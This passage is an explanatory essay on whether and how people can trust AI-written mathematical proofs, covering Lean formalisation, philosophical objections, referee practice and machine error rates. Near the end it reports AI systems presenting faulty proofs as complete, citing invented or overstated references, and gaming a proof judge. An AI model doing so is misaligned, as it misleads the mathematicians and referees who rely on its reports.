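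*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) measured an earlier OpenAI release of ten proofs and found that people needed to read only 0.263% of the Lean code to check the statements. The statement of a conjecture by Alain Connes takes up 223 lines. A person could read them in an afternoon, but judging whether they say what Connes meant requires an expert in his field who is also fluent in Lean. According to OpenAI's records, no human expert had made that check.

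Other statements are much longer. Buzzard's post on Xena describes the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Stating the theorem requires definitions that take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

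The checked proof is good evidence against some errors in the definitions but not others. According to the theorem, every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a faulty definition left one of the groups off the list, the statement would be false and Axiom's system couldn't have proved it. But if a faulty definition put too many groups on the list, the statement would be easier to prove than the real theorem. In the worst case, an entry that covered every group would make the theorem trivial, like the misstatement about n − n³.

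A careful audit can detect both kinds of error. The team that formalised the theorem behind MIP\* = RE, a result about quantum computing, worked with one of the original paper's authors to check the statement and everything it relied on, down to Lean's most basic definitions. They looked for extra assumptions and weakened conclusions.

### DeMillo and Lipton's objections

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading the proof, criticising it, simplifying it and using it elsewhere. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) applies this argument to OpenAI's October manuscripts and makes three objections to relying on Lean.

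DeMillo and Lipton's first objection concerns specification. They doubt that a model can be trusted to choose the right definitions when it translates a conjecture into Lean. Euler's formula, for example, says that a solid with flat faces has V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube satisfies it, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cubical cavity inside has twice as many of each, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Euler had no precise definition of a polyhedron that excluded such cases, and mathematicians took about a century to find one.

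The example is a better argument against informal proofs. If Euler had used a definition that allowed cavities, Lean would have rejected his proof, and he would have had to find out why. DeMillo and Lipton can still say that looking for the right definition was the most valuable part of the work, and that a formal proof doesn't find the definition for anyone. But they go too far when they predict that formal provers will "always report FAILED" on truly interesting theorems. Lean has accepted proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis.

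DeMillo and Lipton next object that trusting a checker leads to a regress. The kernel is a program that depends on a compiler, which depends on an operating system, and someone has to trust each of these. They cite a 1984 lecture in which Ken Thompson showed that inspecting a program's source code isn't enough to establish that the program can be trusted, because the tools that process the code could also be at fault. They add that independent checkers can miss the same error.

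The remaining risk can become very small despite the regress. For Alpöge's proof, people ran checkers written in several programming languages. Two, `con-leche` and `con-ron`, come with formal proofs that they can never accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Breitner, who created `con-leche`, explains that such a proof also rules out flaws in Lean's underlying logic, which ordinary checkers would all share. A program has to check that proof too, so the regress doesn't end. Human referees also face a regress, since nobody can prove that their judgment is reliable.

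DeMillo and Lipton then suppose that the specification and the checker are both perfect, and ask, "So what?" In their view, a verified but unreadable proof gives one bit of information and no more insight than the trillionth digit of π. They argue that a proof is useful because people can apply its ideas to other problems.

One bit can still be very useful if we learn from it that an important theorem is true. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number n is prime, which repeats a simple calculation with different starting values. Eric Bach later showed that if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds, trying every starting value up to 2(ln n)² is enough to be certain. For a number with about 100 digits, that is about 106,000 values. Alpöge's code proves the part of the hypothesis that the test needs, so anyone can now use the test to prove that a number is prime, without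 knowing anything about theta lifts. Mathematicians have also proved many other theorems by assuming the hypothesis, and these now hold without that assumption.

DeMillo and Lipton anticipate this objection and answer that interesting work based on a conjecture keeps its value even if the conjecture is false. That may be true of the ideas, but someone who wants to know whether a particular number is prime needs a correct answer.

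They also challenge AI companies to present one result at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, where a representative would explain it, defend the definitions and answer the audience's questions. This would test comprehension well. Alpöge might have failed it on the day he released his proof, even though the theorem was true. The audience could also put the same questions to Claude, to test the system rather than its presenter.

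### Whether people need to be able to read a proof

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that Alpöge's code isn't what mathematicians have traditionally meant by a proof. Proofs have been intelligible and shareable, meaning that mathematicians can grasp the ideas and pass them on. They think a proof needs both qualities to justify belief in a theorem, and that it should also let a reader, in principle, check the argument without taking anyone's word for it.

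Someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because the Lean community certified it is relying on testimony. But a person can also download the code, run several checkers and read the statement, and so rely on software and their own reading rather than another mathematician's word. Not everyone can do this. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and needed a machine with 96 processor cores and about 500 gigabytes of memory. The compact proof of the Riemann hypothesis is easier to check, and Rubinstein's comparison with all six checkers took five hours.

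A person could in principle read the code as well. At ten seconds a line, reading the original 17 million lines would take about 24 years of full-time work, while reading Sernau's readable edition would take about five months. Understanding the code would take longer, but the proof is now short enough for someone to try.

De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians often have to trust one another, and that readable proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. A readable proof can also fail altogether. For example, Alessandro Masullo's rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 940 pages of prose, and McBurnett reports that it depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

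Their argument is strongest as a point about reasons. Someone who has run the checkers has a good reason to believe that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but it has nothing to do with primes or zeros, and they would have the same kind of reason to believe any other theorem checked in Lean. They still lack a mathematical reason, which only the ideas in the proof can provide.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised a similar issue in 1979, in response to Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem. He said a proof should be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through all of it. Nobody could do this with the computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem partly meant accepting the result of an experiment, because the reliability of computers is a matter for physics and engineering. He illustrated the worry with imaginary Martian mathematicians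 who accept statements simply because a genius called Simon says they are true.

People have much better evidence that Lean is reliable than the Martians have that Simon is, because Lean's rules are public and independently written checkers apply them to the same proof. Appel and Haken, by contrast, used programs written specifically for the four-color theorem. In 2005 Georges Gonthier removed most of the doubt about the theorem by completing a formal proof of it in Coq, another proof checker.

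In another respect, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is worse than Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and argued that every map must contain at least one. Their computer confirmed that none could occur in a smallest map that needs five colours, so there is no smallest such map, and therefore no map needs five colours. Readers could follow this argument and leave the cases to the computer. When Alpöge released his code, readers had no comparable account of the main argument, and the hard estimate is still difficult to explain.

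### What correctness is worth

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value. They call a proof formally correct if someone could translate it into a formal system. A proof has epistemic value if it is well suited to the purposes for which mathematicians use proofs.

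Weatherall and Wolfson argue against what philosophers call the Standard View, on which an informal proof justifies a theorem because a corresponding formal proof exists, even if nobody has written it. In their view, good informal proofs can be formalised because logicians designed formal systems to capture the reasoning that mathematicians already accepted, so being formalisable isn't what makes those proofs good. If a proof can't be formalised, that is still a warning that its reasoning differs from reasoning that has worked before.

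A proof may not have to be correct to be useful. Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was faulty, but mathematicians used its method for almost a century. Heawood, who found the gap, used the method to prove that five colours are always enough, and Appel and Haken later developed it further. By contrast, the padded proof that 6 divides n³ − n is correct, but a reader learns little from it that they couldn't learn from a shorter one.

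None of this is a reason to doubt a theorem that Lean has accepted. Weatherall and Wolfson agree that formal and mathematical correctness generally coincide. They conclude that generating correct proofs doesn't in itself contribute to mathematics, and note that many supporters of the Standard View would agree. But their definition of epistemic value covers everything that mathematicians want from proofs. A correct proof may be enough for someone who only needs to know that the primality test works.

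### Using the theorem and using the proof

Understanding a proof matters much more for extending it than for applying the theorem. A mathematician can apply the Riemann hypothesis with only the statement and a reason to believe it, but adapting a proof of it to a different problem requires a person or a machine to know which parts would still work.

People have already reused one of the ideas, which reached other mathematicians through a few lines of prose rather than the 17 million lines of Lean. A footnote in Alpöge's announcement suggests a new proof of a theorem by Pierre Deligne, which concerns equations over finite number systems and already had three proofs. Someone uploaded an AI-written expansion of the suggestion. Zhang (2026) found the expansion poorly polished and wrote a clearer account, *On an elementary proof of Weil II*.

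McBurnett reports that Axiom made a larger extension within ten days of the release, adapting the method to a more general form of the hypothesis, for whole families of number systems beyond the ordinary integers. The result assumes three published theorems that nobody has yet formalised as part of it. If AI systems did most of this work, the extension counts against DeMillo and Lipton's claim that unreadable proofs are useless, because the systems were able to use ideas from code that people can't follow.

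The extension would also resemble a variation test, but there was no control group, and it is unclear how much Axiom's mathematicians contributed. It shows that the method can be reused, but not whether a machine understood why the method works.

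## Trust in a proof that no computer has checked

More than half of the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October came without any Lean code, so anyone who wants to rely on them has only the prose. Lean's kernel checks every step of a formal proof whether or not anybody understands the argument, but someone has to understand a prose proof to find its mistakes and decide which of them matter.

### A thousand steps

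Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, each with a 99.9% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that every step is right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 99% chance, the error rate could be no higher than about one step in 100,000.

In *Reliability of mathematical inference*, Avigad (2020) does a similar calculation for someone who checks a formal proof by fallible means. With a 1% chance of misjudging each step, the checker has about a 37% chance of assessing all 100 steps of a proof correctly, and less than a 2% chance for 400 steps. An informal proof gives the reader less information than a formal one, and it usually depends on theorems from earlier papers, which may contain errors.

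Yet mathematicians routinely rely on long proofs and seldom have to give up an important theorem. One reason is that people can repair errors. The proof in the example has one error on average. If authors and readers find and repair 95% of errors, the chance that none remains rises from 37% to about 95%. Making an error twenty times less likely at every step would have the same effect.

### How structure protects a proof

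Avigad's explanation is that mathematicians design proofs to survive mistakes, much as engineers design bridges. He describes three strategies.

Authors reduce what the reader has to check by relating a proof to one the reader already knows. For example, someone who knows why whole numbers factor into primes in only one way can check the same theorem for the Gaussian integers by looking only at where the two systems differ.

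They also make errors easy to see. Avigad recalls a talk in which Jonathan Borwein showed a computer's answer to a complicated sum. The answer was negative even though none of the terms was, and Borwein counted this as a merit of the software because nobody would believe the answer. Stating a lemma as generally as possible similarly helps expose errors, because it prompts readers to look for a counterexample.

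The third strategy is redundancy. If an author can see three independent ways to prove a step, and each has a 25% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 64.

Dividing a proof into lemmas helps with all three. The rest of the proof uses only a lemma's statement, so the author can often replace a faulty proof of the lemma without changing anything else.

These protections work best for people who understand the proof's plan. Suppose the factoring proof that 6 divides n³ − n mistakenly gave the product as (n − 1)n(n + 2). A reader who expects three consecutive integers will notice the error at once and know that the last factor should be n + 1. If the factoring proof can't be repaired, the remainder proof also establishes the theorem.

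Avigad presents this as a defence of the Standard View, the account of informal proof that Weatherall and Wolfson reject. Larvor (2022) replies in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference* that Avigad's observations are just what critics of that view need. Both sides can accept that structure makes proofs more reliable.

A proof's structure can also make readers more confident than they should be. *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* (2020) models three proofs as networks of claims, in which confidence can pass from premises to conclusions and back. With an error rate of 1% per step, even weak initial beliefs grow into near certainty. But the model describes what a reader would believe, and a faulty proof could produce the same certainty if its claims all seemed to support one another.

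### What padding does to these protections

A padded machine proof keeps some of these protections in a weaker form.

| Protection | What a padded proof may keep | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Lemmas | Exact statements that a referee can test one at a time | A clear view of which lemmas the theorem needs |
| Visible errors | Long calculations written out in full | Any sign of which steps are difficult |
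| Redundancy | Unused facts that could support a second argument | Any indication that they could |
| Repair by the author | A system that someone can ask for a correction | An author known to understand the plan |

In First Proof's second batch, the UCLA system's solution to a problem about matroids had serious gaps, but the referees could trace them to two lemmas. ProofCouncil's solution to the combinatorics problem was valid but put every step into a single proof, which made it harder to read.

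Padding is different from redundancy, but a good reader can sometimes turn padding into redundancy. If the six cases in the padded proof that 6 divides n³ − n contained a mistake, a reader could discard them and build a proof from the unused lines about odd functions and differences. A reader who didn't see how to do this would only have more lines to check.

Suppose only 500 of a proof's 1,000 steps matter. With the same error rate as before, the chance that all 500 are right is about 61%, so padding doesn't make the theorem less secure. But a referee who can't tell which steps matter has to check all 1,000. On average, half of the errors will be harmless, and the referee has to work out which ones.

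Referees can't check everything even in papers written by humans. D'Alessandro's *Transferable and Fixable Proofs* cites a survey in which about half of mathematics journal editors said referees should check some of a paper's arguments in detail, but not necessarily all. It also cites Line Andersen's interviews with seven mathematicians. When refereeing, these mathematicians usually ask whether each intermediate result is plausible and whether the author's methods could prove it, then read only the surprising parts line by line. At leading journals, the median time from submission to acceptance is already more than a year and a half.

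Tanswell and Berg point out that this way of refereeing is better at catching human mistakes than machine ones. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says that models may bury a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation, or cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is. Terence Tao says in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that bad mathematicians used to give themselves away by writing badly and emphasising the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal".

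Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If one step in a 1,000-step proof is fatally wrong, a referee who checks 100 random steps has a 10% chance of finding it. Yu and Jia (2025) argue in *Truth Without Comprehension* that sampling gives even less assurance for enormous computer searches. They also suggest that machine proofs may resist compression, because removing any step could break them. Sernau and colleagues' compact edition of the Riemann hypothesis proof is a major exception.

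### Transferability

In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, Easwaran (2009) asks why mathematicians accept long proofs with gaps but reject some arguments that are far less likely to be wrong. His main example is Michael Rabin's version of Miller's primality test. If a number isn't prime, at least three quarters of the possible starting values will reveal this. The probability that such a number passes the test for k randomly chosen values is therefore at most 1/4ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for ten values. Passing the test for that many values is strong evidence that a number is prime.

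Easwaran says this argument isn't transferable. An argument is transferable if a relevant expert would become convinced of the conclusion just by considering its steps. Here the reader also has to trust the author, because the text can't show whether the author chose the ten values at random or dishonestly listed ten that happened to pass.

A transferable proof may have gaps, as long as experts can fill them or see that the claim follows. It may also cite other papers, since readers can look them up. Mathematicians often trust results from outside their own field, but if all the proofs are transferable, no particular step has to rest on somebody's word.

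By this standard, nobody needs to know whether a model understood its proof if the text contains everything an expert needs to check it. *Geometry-Guided Proof Distillation for Sendov's Conjecture* (2026), on the zeros of polynomials and their derivatives, comes close to meeting this standard. The paper builds on a proof architecture that Lech Mazur made public and on a simplification by Tao. Its author used ChatGPT to propose arguments and write code, but treats no output from a language model as mathematical evidence. The proof depends on the written analysis and a finite list of numbers that readers can check. The program that found the numbers is available, but the checkers don't use it.

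Readers can't follow many machine proofs from one line to the next without trusting the model, because it calls the hardest step "standard" or cites a theorem that isn't in the paper it names. Length causes a different problem. Even if an expert could in principle work through a 10,000-page proof without trusting its author, they might still have to rely on other people's reports about most of it.

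A proof can be transferable, meaning that experts are convinced by considering its steps rather than by taking the author's word, and still be invalid. Experts accepted Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem after considering its steps. A fluent but faulty machine proof could convince experts in the same way.

Critics have raised two objections to Easwaran's criterion. Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, argues that random tests pass any suitable version of it. D'Alessandro argues that it is too strict, because mathematicians knowingly accept proofs that contain real errors. Grigori Perelman's papers on the Poincaré conjecture included incorrect statements and incomplete arguments. Others corrected the papers using his methods and still credit him with the proof.

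D'Alessandro proposes that an acceptable proof only has to be "corrigible", meaning that it is right in outline, has a workable plan, and experts could fix any errors in it with existing methods. He keeps Easwaran's requirement that readers be able to check each step in principle.

First Proof's editors applied a similar standard. A solution with an error could still pass if the referee was confident enough that a mathematician in the field could fix it without anyone having to review the correction. Some solutions narrowly missed this standard. One referee thought an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite ProofCouncil's solution about von Neumann algebras. The referees of its matroid solution spent a long time on a missing step that they believed was probably true, but found only some ideas for proving it.

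When a proof has a flaw, its human authors normally do most of the work of fixing it. After Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a referee found a serious flaw, and Wiles took another year to fix it. People can also ask a model to fix its own proof, but there is little evidence on how often it would succeed with a research problem. A model that had passed comprehension and variation tests on the proof would be a better candidate to fix it, because it would have shown that it can explain what the broken part was for.

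### How often machine-written proofs are wrong

The Sociable reports that in February 2026, AI systems confidently offered proofs of all ten problems in First Proof's first batch, and only two were correct. In June, the best system passed six of ten problems. On October's new problems, the five systems listed in *From Solvers to Research* passed between zero and nine.

A system can fail to solve a problem without presenting a faulty proof. In at least five of the 22 solutions that failed in June, the system admitted that the solution was incomplete, according to the summaries by Abouzaid and colleagues, although in one of these it then went on as if the solution were complete. The October scoring rewarded systems that didn't waste a referee's time, since an incorrect solution could score below zero, while a blank one or an admitted partial result scored zero.

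The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) treats leaving out a difficult argument that the proof needs as a substantial error in olympiad solutions. For research problems, it treats the same omission as minor if the solution states the claim and gives a coherent route to it, and nobody has shown that the route fails. Models often skip the hardest step, so a proof could fail under the olympiad rule but pass under the research rule.

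False or unsupported citations are among the most common faults. Referees flagged wrong, irrelevant or invented references in at least 12 of the 39 solutions in June. Some were easy to correct, but others were given in place of the main step of the proof. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that after one wrong intermediate claim, every later step can be locally valid, so the error may not be obvious.

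There is much less evidence on how often experts miss such errors. Before its team entered First Proof, ProofCouncil solved a problem that one of the team had submitted, and three outside experts judged the argument "likely correct". According to *ProofCouncil* (2026), the experts and the submitter have since verified most of it while preparing a publication. A first expert reading can therefore be tentative even when the argument has held up so far.

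Experts also miss errors in their own material. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) notes that the research group Epoch AI reviewed the 350 problems in FrontierMath, a test written by mathematicians. An AI-assisted check flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After a human review, Epoch AI revised 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% in all. The problems require short answers rather than proofs, so the 42% doesn't measure how often experts miss errors in proofs.

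Two independent referees could provide an estimate of how many errors in a proof remain unfound. Suppose one finds six errors, the other finds four, and three errors are on both lists. The second referee found half of the errors that the first found, which suggests that the second finds about half of all errors and that there are about eight. Together the referees found seven, so they probably missed one. The true number could well be higher, because an error that is hard for one expert to see is usually hard for another.

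Model judges have weaknesses too. *GTBench* (2026), a test on graph theory, found that human graders agreed only moderately with each other, and that a model agreed with them to about the same degree. But the model seemed to have trouble with subtle errors about definitions in long proofs. Using several judges helps only if they are separate. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a run in which a prover announced a false result and the system recorded three rejections. Two were genuine and the third came from a technical error, but the stored votes looked identical.

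Formalising a proof should catch errors that both people and models miss, provided that the formal statement is right. OpenAI's three retracted manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, are consistent with this, but all three shared the same error. Avigad notes that formalising human proofs sometimes uncovers minor errors and omissions. For machine-written prose proofs, it would be useful to measure what share of those accepted by experts later need a new idea before Lean accepts them.

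### Whether a good record could replace understanding

People trust a thermometer because it has been right before, though few of them could explain how it works. Hamami (2020) examines a version of this idea, which he calls the reliability argument, in *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics*. Mathematicians make mistakes, so proof as people practise it is reliable only to a certain degree. On this argument, if another process is at least as reliable, it seems reasonable to accept its results too.

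For someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, this is a strong argument. A system's track record also helps a referee decide how suspicious to be. Suppose a referee misjudges 5% of proofs, roughly the rate implied by how often human judges agreed about competition problems. If 45% of a system's proofs are valid, a proof the referee accepts has about a 94% chance of being valid. If 90% are valid, the chance is over 99%.

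A convincing track record would have to be long. To be 95% confident that a system's error rate is below 1%, testers would need to check about 300 proofs, chosen at random from everything it presents as complete, and find no errors. For a rate below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000. They would also need a reliable way to find errors, ideally formalising every proof, and the system would have to stay the same throughout. Companies now replace their models every few months, so a record might be out of date before it was long enough.

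Successes are also easy to miscount. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found solutions that other people had already published (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Even accurate counts can give different impressions depending on which problems they include. *ProofCouncil* leaves out the First Proof problem on which its system failed for technical reasons, and reports six passes out of nine against four for GPT-5.5 Pro alone. With that problem included, the scores are six and five out of ten.

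Three of the 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's own release have been retracted, or 0.4%, but the true error rate could be higher because nobody has checked all the others. The manuscripts also came from about 4,000 problems, and the company may have chosen the ones that looked soundest. If so, the retraction rate reflects that selection as well as the model's reliability, and wouldn't apply to a proof that somebody else got from the model.

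A track record can be even more misleading when the new proof is much longer. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time on proofs of 100 steps. If its errors are independent and equally likely at every step, it would be right only about 90% of the time on proofs of 1,000 steps and 37% on proofs of 10,000. A good record on First Proof's short problems is therefore weak evidence that a manuscript as long as the Navier-Stokes one is correct.

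The comparison with a thermometer also fails if a system has learned to satisfy the people or models who keep its record. Training that rewards proofs for passing a judge also rewards errors that the judge overlooks. Tao told Live Science that AI systems with a goal "will cheat like crazy to achieve the goal". A system could then build a perfect record with that judge while its remaining errors became harder to find. An independent check, such as formalising a random sample of its proofs, would reveal this.

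Someone who believes a theorem because of the system's record is also relying on where the proof came from, which transferability is supposed to make unnecessary. The record covers only the kind of success that people counted. Easwaran repeats a friend's remark that the logician Boris Zilber is "everywhere locally wrong but globally right", because his conjectures fail but lead others to good theorems. A system might likewise have an excellent record on final theorems but a poor one on the lemmas in their proofs. People could then safely use its theorems, but a mathematician who wanted to borrow a lemma would still have to check its proof.
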